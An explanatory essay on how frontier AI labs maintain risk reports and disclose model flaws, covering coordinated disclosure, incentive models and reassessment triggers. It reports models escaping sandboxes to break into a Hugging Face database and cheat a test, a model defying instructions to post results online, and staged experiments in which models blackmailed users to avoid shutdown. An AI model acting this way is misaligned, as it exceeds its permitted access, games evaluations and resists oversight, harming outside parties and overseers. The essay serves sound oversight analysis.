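# Keeping an AI lab's risk assessments current and reporting the flaws it finds

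## What a risk profile is, and what counts as a flaw

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them, the AI labs, are the first to learn what a new model can do and how it fails, which gives them two jobs. Each lab has to keep an up-to-date account of the risks its models pose, called its risk profile, and report newly found flaws to people who can act on them, such as other developers, governments, users or a company whose computers the model has just broken into. The two jobs are hard to do separately, because a new flaw can change the profile, and a lab without a current profile will struggle to tell how much a new flaw matters.

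### From training to release

A model of this kind starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first until the model predicts text well, and then until it is good at tasks such as writing software and behaves roughly as the developer wants. Developers don't program the resulting abilities individually, so the lab has to discover them by testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the labs' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

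OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. Anthropic followed the same order with Claude Opus 4.6, using the model internally before releasing it, according to the company's February *Risk Report* (2026).

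At every stage the lab sees things that outsiders do not. During training and testing, it has evaluation results and transcripts of what the model did, often for versions without the usual safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter on requests, an access limit or a security control.) During internal deployment, it gains experience with a model whose existence may not be public. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, the top of its existing line, and did not plan to release it. Outsiders learned of the model from Anthropic's own risk report. After release, the lab can study use across all its customers, while each customer sees only their own.

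A model can also do damage before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026. In one, models without their guardrails cheated on a test of hacking skill by escaping their isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and also hosted the test's answers. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them.

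A lab may have records of a serious incident without having read them. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders did not have the material for a search on that scale, but even Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case.

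### The parts of a risk profile

A risk profile starts with threat models, which are specific accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm. It also includes evidence of what the lab's models can do and how they tend to behave, a description of the safeguards in place, and a judgment of how much risk remains despite them. A risk report is a dated, published document that sets out the profile and the reasoning behind it.

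The February report's treatment of chemical and biological weapons shows how the parts fit together. The threat model is an individual or small group with limited resources who uses a model to obtain a weapon of a kind that already exists. The evidence is that Opus 4.6 did well on tests of biology and chemistry, which would be worrying on its own. To reduce the risk, Anthropic filters requests in real time, vets customers who are exempt from the filters, searches for widely available jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and protects the weights against theft. It rates the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". A reader who doubts that rating can question specific safeguards. For instance, the filters may be weaker than the lab thinks, or a thief might get the weights and run the model without filters.

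A system card, which a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results, is narrower than a risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers one model and its evaluations before deployment. The February risk report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and examines security and other safeguards as well as the models. A model that stays inside the lab may never get a system card, so outsiders are most likely to read about it in a risk report.

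Much of the evidence in risk reports comes from system cards, which in turn draw on the risk reports' judgments about the company. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reason. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developer and users did not intend.

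Every risk report needs a coverage date, the date up to which it is meant to be complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows at most 30 days between that date and publication. A report can be complete only about what the lab knew. The February report focused on Opus 4.6 and found the risk of sabotage by AI models to be very low but not negligible. In January, an early version of that model had been inside a third party's system, and nobody at the company had noticed. The finding may have been a fair reading of the evidence the company knew about, but some of the relevant evidence was in company logs that nobody had read.

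### Flaws, vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents

A flaw is any behaviour of a model or its safeguards that the developer did not intend, whether or not it has caused harm. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a very similar definition, but it covers only the model.

Suppose a small hotel lets an AI assistant answer its email and manage its bookings. When a guest asks about the cancellation policy, the assistant sometimes mistakes the question for a cancellation request and cancels the booking. This tendency is a flaw even if no guest has asked about the policy yet.

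A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit and that has a specific fix. The hotel's assistant comes with a filter that should block instructions from strangers, but the filter does not read attachments. A competitor could attach a page telling the assistant to cancel every booking in August, and the assistant would do it. The developer can fix this by making the filter read attachments. The habit of misreading questions has no similarly simple fix.

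Suppose a hotel's AI assistant cancels a family's booking by mistake, and the receptionist notices and restores it. This is a near miss, an event in which a flaw could have caused harm but did not. If the assistant makes the same mistake on the receptionist's day off, and another family arrives at eleven at night to find the hotel full, that is an incident, an event in which a flaw caused harm.

Usage varies on the last two terms. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also treat a flaw as a condition and an incident as an event, but they count near misses as incidents, and as of July 2025 they found no agreed definition. Anyone comparing two labs' incident figures should check what each lab counted. The same flaw was behind both of the hotel's bad cancellations, and the difference was who happened to be at the desk. A developer that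 hears only about harm will learn of such a flaw a week late or later.

### Coordinated disclosure, and why AI flaws fit it badly

People in software security have some thirty years of practice in deciding what to do with a newly found weakness. Publishing it immediately warns users but gives attackers a method before a repair exists. Keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it, and puts little pressure on the software's maker to repair it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after they have had time to act. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Cattell and colleagues give an example from AI, in which Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce pieces of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published 90 days later.

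Several public systems support coordinated disclosure. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), managed by the MITRE Corporation, has catalogued publicly known vulnerabilities since 1999. Companion systems identify the affected product, classify the weakness and score its severity. Following the disclosure process helps finders show good faith and avoid legal trouble. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

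The first difficulty in applying this system to AI flaws is its definition of a vulnerability. Under the CVE definition, someone must be able to exploit the weakness to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that treats one group of people worse than another has a serious flaw, but that flaw may not meet the definition. Security weaknesses can also be left out. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's AI malware detector, the coordination body CERT issued a note about it, but the weakness never received a CVE entry.

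People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of one missed message has little value, and that even thousands may lead only to routine retraining. But a reliable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable to a developer even once. Most flaws fall between expected errors and unacceptable failures, and both sides can misjudge them. The reporter may have collected an unrepresentative sample, and the developer may dismiss a valid report as ordinary error.

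A programmer can often close a software vulnerability by correcting some code, but to fix a flaw in an AI model, a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Customers who use the model over the internet often cannot tell which version they are using. If the flawed behaviour stops, they cannot easily check why, and it may return in a later version. In such a case, an embargo that lasts until the fix is released has no obvious end.

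The same flaw may also appear in several companies' models. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models from across the industry, including Anthropic's, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were staged, so they don't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. But the results suggest that someone who reports a flaw to only one developer may leave others with the same problem, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

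Cattell and colleagues want to keep the private report and the delay but change what counts as reportable. Under their proposal, a developer publishes a statement of what its system is for and what its known limits are. A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs that contradict the statement. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data too sensitive to show the reporter. Samples from accepted reports go into periodic automatic checks to catch flaws that return. If enough people adopt a use the developer never listed, that use also comes within scope.

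The weak point is that the developer writes the statement, so a company that promises little is open to few valid reports. Cattell and colleagues come close to making this point when they contrast the extensive documentation for Meta's Llama 2 with Mistral's, which they consider too sparse for the process to work. Their rule on common uses partly fixes this, provided that someone other than the developer decides which uses are common.

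### Who may need to be told

Coordinated disclosure developed for cases in which outsiders find a flaw and report it to a company. A frontier lab often finds and repairs the flaw itself, and has to ask who else could act on what it knows. Other developers may have the same flaw. Governments may need to protect their own systems or prepare for wider harm. Affected parties, as Hugging Face was in July, have systems to secure and may not know anything has happened. Users include businesses that build on the model, such as the hotel, which could switch off automatic cancellations if warned. The public, including independent researchers, needs enough information to judge whether the lab's account of its risks is accurate.

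These groups need different details. A working jailbreak would help another lab test its filters, but the hotel doesn't need it and a criminal could use it. Some of the information also comes from outside the lab. Wei and Heim list users, victims, outside organisations and companies' employees as possible sources of incident reports, and argue that knowledge of AI failures is likely to be scattered among them.

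AI companies have promised to share such information since at least 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, but only those they released to the public.

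## Why a lab would do this, and the reasons against

The companies that made the 2023 commitments did so voluntarily, and keeping them costs money and is sometimes embarrassing. The argument for keeping them anyway has five premises. Models' abilities change faster than one-off assessments can track. Safeguards take time to build, so a lab needs warning well before a model becomes dangerous. The lab developing a model sees evidence of its risks before anyone else. A flaw in one lab's models is likely to exist in other labs' models too. Most of the harm falls on people outside the lab. If all five are true, a lab should keep its risk profile current and tell others about the flaws it finds.

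### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that AI abilities change quickly. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, it went from below the level of world-class experts to comfortably above it. An assessment from the start of that year would have been badly out of date by the end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors.

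Frequent reassessment is only useful if the tests are informative, though. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A lab in this position could update its risk profile every month and still not know whether the risk was high or low, so it needs better tests as well as more frequent ones.

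Developers need early warning because of what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls the evidence dilemma. They have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, and if they wait for the evidence, the safeguards may come too late. The paper proposes forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous threshold and starting work on the safeguards early enough to have them ready.

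Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how early a lab needs to start planning its safeguards. Its policy of September 2023 described a stricter set for more capable models, which the company turned on in May 2025 and was still improving in February 2026. Other safeguards are further away. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

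One objection is that a lab could spend years preparing for dangers that never arrive. Shah and colleagues limit this waste by preparing for capabilities they can foresee and leaving more speculative ones for later. Their approach assumes what they call continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Even if that holds, a lab may not have much time. If AI speeds up AI research, a series of gradual steps could happen within a few months, and a lab that had correctly forecast every step could still fail to have its safeguards ready.

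The developer almost certainly sees the evidence first, but that doesn't mean it judges the evidence well. A lab has a financial interest in a low estimate of its own risk, and Anthropic overlooked its model's January break-in for months. Seeing the evidence first is a good reason for a lab to tell others what it knows, but a poor reason for them to accept its conclusions.

There is also some evidence that flaws recur across labs. In his September essay, Amodei says that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own doing. Breaches through testing vendors also affected four labs. But some flaws are local, and a mistake in one company's sandbox settings may not exist anywhere else. A rival with the same flaw might also have found it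 anyway, in which case a warning saves only search time. The value of a warning therefore depends on how likely the rival is to have the flaw and how much sooner the warning lets the rival fix it.

Hugging Face had no part in building the models that broke into its database, and the victims of a weapon or a cyberattack need not be customers of the lab whose model helped. This may be the strongest moral reason for a lab to warn people, and it is also the main reason to expect that a company looking after its profits will warn them too little.

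### Two meanings of staying ahead

AI companies sometimes describe this work as staying ahead of the capabilities curve. This can mean understanding what models can do before they become dangerous, or it can mean building the strongest models in order to study them. Someone could fully support the first and still think the second is a terrible idea.

Anthropic does both, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out its case for building. Amodei argues that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will exist whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that how dangerous it is depends on the choices its builders make. A careful company at the frontier can publish its safety methods for others to use, show that responsible practices are affordable, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. Competition then pushes other companies to match it, which Amodei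 calls a "Race to the Top".

Amodei's best example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

He also has a scientific reason for wanting strong models to study. In the September essay, he compares research on the risks of the much weaker models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them about what goes wrong.

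The record gives this case some support. Within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic takes some of the credit. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let evaluators in too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In both cases, the rivals may have had their own reasons. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that this mostly failed because the evidence was too ambiguous and governments moved slowly.

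The usual reply is that a company at the frontier intensifies the race it warns about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies rushing out releases after a competitor announces a breakthrough, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage and makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers who are trying to be responsible will still disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

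*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, under different maximum levels of risk. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. Real labs have boards, lawyers and customers, so this result is only suggestive. But if labs behave similarly, a careful leader could make the companies behind it less careful just by being ahead.

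Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This seems important to me because it suggests that a lab could stay slightly behind the leader and keep part of the benefit while doing less to speed up everyone else. Amodei would answer that the leader influences other companies more. It is difficult to know which effect is larger, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

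A lab that already has a frontier model has the same knowledge, and the same reasons to share it, whatever the answer. But people do confuse the two meanings. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its testing for dangerous capabilities "helps us move faster, not slower". Testing that speeds a company up can still be good, but it isn't evidence that the company is being cautious.

### What a lab stands to gain or lose

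Some reasons for reporting flaws are selfish, which makes them more dependable in some ways. One is to earn trust. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that being technically ahead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. If a company reports its own failures, customers also have some reason to believe it when it reports none.

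Legal liability gives a lab reasons both to report flaws and to keep quiet about them. A company that knew of a danger and warned nobody is likely to look worse in court than one that gave a warning. But a written warning is also proof of what the company knew and when, so its lawyers may prefer not to have one.

Labs that report early can influence the rules that later bind everyone. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI is developing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, and Lehane hopes it will inform federal requirements. A company has little to change when its existing practice becomes law, but its competitors may have to change a lot. This gives labs an incentive to go first, and gives legislators a reason to ask whether the practice is good.

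Finally, a lab that warns its rivals may receive warnings in return. This could be worth more than the other benefits, but it depends on what the rivals do.

The reasons against are more immediate. Staff have to investigate the flaw, write it up and answer questions when they could be working on the next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists reasons why companies keep quiet about attacks on their computers, and most of these reasons also apply to AI labs. Companies worry about breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, losing sales, and a fall in their share price. They get no reward for sharing. Competitors can also use the information without contributing any themselves, which economists call free riding.

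A report may also leak to attackers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a case in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. In another case, a security firm accused CERT of passing the firm's reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and stopped working with CERT. A lab can reduce this danger by leaving out details the recipient doesn't need, but the warning must still contain enough detail to be useful.

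### Whether knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Even without a leak, information could do harm by changing how rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

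What the teams do depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** All n teams choose the same safety level, µ/(en), or total safety if that comes to 1 or more.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Strong teams can afford to be careful. Weak teams cut their precautions, which matters only when every team is weak, because otherwise a stronger one wins.
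- **Every team knows every capability.** The strongest team looks at the size of its lead. Its safety level is the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader takes very few precautions.

Surprisingly, teams can be safer when they know less. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

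In this model, total ignorance is never less safe than private or public information, but public information is sometimes safer than private. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1.5, the chance of disaster is 33% if capabilities are private and 30% if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, and to keep their knowledge private in the opposite case.

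The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the race has one winner and that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. It also assumes that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make agreements or respond to what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements require.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a danger in secrecy. Instead of assuming that everyone chooses once, their model has two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can sustain restraint but not permanent racing, because each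 has too much to lose. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

Restraint is harder to maintain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the losses to everyone else.

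Real labs watch each other and adjust over years, so the newer model looks more realistic to me on this point. Neither model resembles the industry closely enough to settle how much a lab should publish about its capabilities.

The information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about who is ahead, and a flaw report need not reveal that. If a lab tells its rivals that a common type of filter fails to read attachments, they learn how to make their own filters safer with little loss of speed, but nothing about the lab's position in the race. The model leaves out safety improvements that barely slow a lab down.

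One complication is that a rival might use the time it saves on safety to go faster. Another is that some flaw reports reveal capabilities, because a lab can hardly explain that its model hacked out of a sandbox without revealing that the model can do this. But the lab can often leave out benchmark scores and training methods. So the race model is a reason to write flaw reports carefully, and I don't think it is a reason to withhold them. It applies more directly to the account of capabilities in a risk report, where Fudenberg and Koh's result favors openness.

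### The economics of sharing security information

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to share information about attacks on their computers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending and with any information it receives from the other firm.

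In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is 1 divided by the product of (the firm's own spending + 1) and (the information it receives + 1). Suppose a breach costs the firm $100. If it receives no information, its best choice is to spend $9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. Its total expected cost is $19, with $9 in spending and $10 in expected losses. If it receives information worth $3, it can cut its own spending to $4 and still halve the chance of a breach to 5%. Its total expected cost falls to $9.

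Sharing always lowers costs in this model, but it doesn't always improve security. In a second example, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. An AI lab might make the same choice about safety work, and outsiders would have good reason to object if they bear most of the losses.

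The more discouraging result is that when each firm can choose how much to share, both share nothing. Sharing information lets the other firm spend less on security, which leaves that firm with less to offer in return, and it does not protect the firm that shared. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy, so that each firm treats the other's losses as its own. Somebody would have to verify those losses, which seems hard for computer breaches and harder for AI flaws. Gordon and colleagues also mention regulation and subsidised insurance.

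Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result with a model that includes customers. Sharing makes customers more confident in both firms' products, so demand rises and the firms have less need to compete on price. If this benefit is large enough compared with the losses from leaks, sharing by one firm leads the other to share more. The effect is stronger in more competitive industries, and a firm that commits to sharing first can lead its rival to share too. Even so, the firms share less than would be best for society. The effect can also reverse if the information substantially lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then charge lower prices. In that case, firms may respond to each other's sharing by sharing less.

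Which result fits AI labs depends on what customers do when a lab discloses a flaw. Some hospitals, for example, will probably become more willing to buy AI from any lab after reading the disclosure, which benefits all the labs. Others will probably move their business to a competitor that has disclosed nothing, so the honest lab loses business while other labs learn from its disclosure.

In both models, the relevant losses fall on the firms themselves. Much of the harm an AI lab causes can fall on people outside it, so labs have less reason to share than either model implies.

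### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lab finds and fixes a flaw in its model. It has four rivals, each with a 50% chance of having the same flaw, so on average two are affected. A warning would let each affected rival fix the flaw three months sooner, and each month of delay causes $1m of harm per affected rival. The warning would therefore avoid $6m of harm on average (two rivals × three months × $1m).

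Telling the rivals costs the lab $0.5m in staff time and legal advice. The warning also has a 5% chance of leaking to attackers, which would cost society $20m, so the expected cost is $1m. Society gains $6m for a total cost of $1.5m, so the warning is clearly worth giving.

On these figures, the lab itself loses money by doing the right thing. The warning avoids $5m of harm, after subtracting the expected harm from a leak. The lab would have borne only 5% of that harm, through lost business for example, so it gains $0.25m. But it pays the full $0.5m for the warning. That leaves it $0.25m worse off, so a lab that cared only about money would keep quiet.

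A few changes would make the warning pay:

| Change | Lab's gain from telling | Lab's cost of telling |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $0.25m | $0.50m |
| A $1m fine for silence, with a 30% chance of being caught | $0.55m | $0.50m |
| A standard reporting channel that cuts the cost of a warning | $0.25m | $0.20m |
| Rivals who give warnings only to labs that give them | $0.55m | $0.50m |

The last row assumes that the lab expects one warning from a rival in return, about a flaw that its own model has a 50% chance of sharing. Fixing the flaw three months sooner would avoid $1.5m of harm on average. If the lab bears 20% of the harm that its own model does, the warning is worth $0.3m to it. Adding this to the original $0.25m gives $0.55m, which is just enough.

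The rivals have to be willing to stop warning a lab that stays silent. If they keep warning it, the lab gets the $0.3m without telling them anything, and silence is again cheaper. But outsiders can't tell a lab that is hiding a flaw from one that hasn't found any. The fine has the same problem. With a 20% chance of being caught, it adds only $0.2m to the expected cost of silence, which isn't enough to make the lab report. Both remedies work better if someone independent can see what the lab has found.

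The warning would do society more harm than good if the chance of a leak were above 27.5%, or if each rival's chance of having the flaw were below 12.5%. A lab that wants to stay silent will be tempted to believe that one of these conditions holds. It should have to write down its estimates before it decides, so that somebody else can check them.

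## Deciding what to cover and when to reassess

A lab that keeps a risk profile has to decide what to cover and how often to reassess. Coverage comes first, because even a careful assessment can be badly wrong if it leaves out the lab's strongest model.

### Models and safeguards

Released models are the easy part of deciding what to cover, because their existence is public. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), every risk report covers all of them.

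A lab trains many experimental models, and most of them add nothing to the risk, so it needs a rule for which internal models to cover. Anthropic's reports cover an internally deployed model if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. They always cover any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

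The August 2026 report, for example, covered Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A report on released models alone would have left out Model 2's higher score.

Anthropic's rule for internal models does not mention chemical and biological weapons, presumably because a model with dangerous knowledge of biology does little harm until outsiders can use it. But contractors are neither employees nor customers, so they are not clearly insiders or outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats took place over eleven months. When deciding which risks to cover, a lab should therefore count everyone who can reach a model without its usual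 safeguards.

The contractor chats are also a reason to assess safeguards separately from models. A filter can be off while the model behind it stays the same, and testing the model won't reveal this. Anthropic's reports must list the safeguards in place on the coverage date and discuss how well they work. They must also describe any noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report, including temporary ones.

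### Rivals' models

The profile should cover rivals' models when a lab's case for going ahead depends on what others already offer. This kind of argument, known as marginal risk analysis, compares the danger with the lab's model to the danger without it. It can be sound, because withholding a new model protects few people if a poisoner can already download one that gives the same help.

But every lab can use the argument at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with any one of four equally capable models, and that using several models doesn't help further. Each lab can truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could use one of the other three. Yet together the labs have raised the attacker's chance of success by four percentage points, and none of them accepts responsibility for the increase.

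Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring the company to report the absolute risk from its models, even if their marginal contribution is small. If the company finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal contribution is small, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its conclusion and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

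The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows such comparisons. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly.

Comparisons can also make a lab more careful. Anthropic has made three promises that depend on its competitors:

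- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, or soon will have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and delay if necessary.
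- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

A lab can test a rival's released model, but it can see very little of the rival's internal models or security. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these promises apply. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when it paused training without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A promise that depends on strong evidence about competitors may never take effect.

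### Calendars and triggers

A lab can reassess on fixed dates or whenever something important changes. Anthropic's 2023 policy did both, requiring the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) and at least every three months. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress.

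In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed testing and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

This explanation is reasonable, since a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability can do more harm than a late one that finds it. But a company that found its deadline inconvenient would probably give the same explanation. Anthropic could have kept the three-month deadline and assigned more people to testing.

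If a lab reassesses on a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a change is big enough to matter. If each of five successive models is 15% better than the last, capability doubles without any obvious jump. In a second post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi similarly complains that results on Anthropic's biology tests improve a little with each model, but Anthropic has not made clear what result would cross the next threshold.

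Triggers are for changes that can't wait for the next scheduled reassessment. The most obvious trigger is a jump in capability, which a lab needs some way to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. A lab that relied on perplexity alone could therefore miss a large improvement in its model's capabilities. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

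New tools or access should also trigger a reassessment. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can use the internet and run code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Granting this access doesn't change the model's weights, so it wouldn't set off a trigger based only on capability.

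Wider internal use increases risk even if the model and its tools stay the same. Suppose a model does something destructive once in every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing this, but a company that gives the model a million tasks should expect it to happen about ten times.

A failed safeguard is also a good reason to reassess risk. Eleven months without filters is longer than Anthropic allows between risk reports, so a lab that waited for its next scheduled assessment could leave such a failure in place for months after finding it.

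The last trigger for reassessment is an incident, including one at another company. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts two days later, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest case in Anthropic's reply to Congress dated from April. Anthropic's regular assessments had missed it for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found it.

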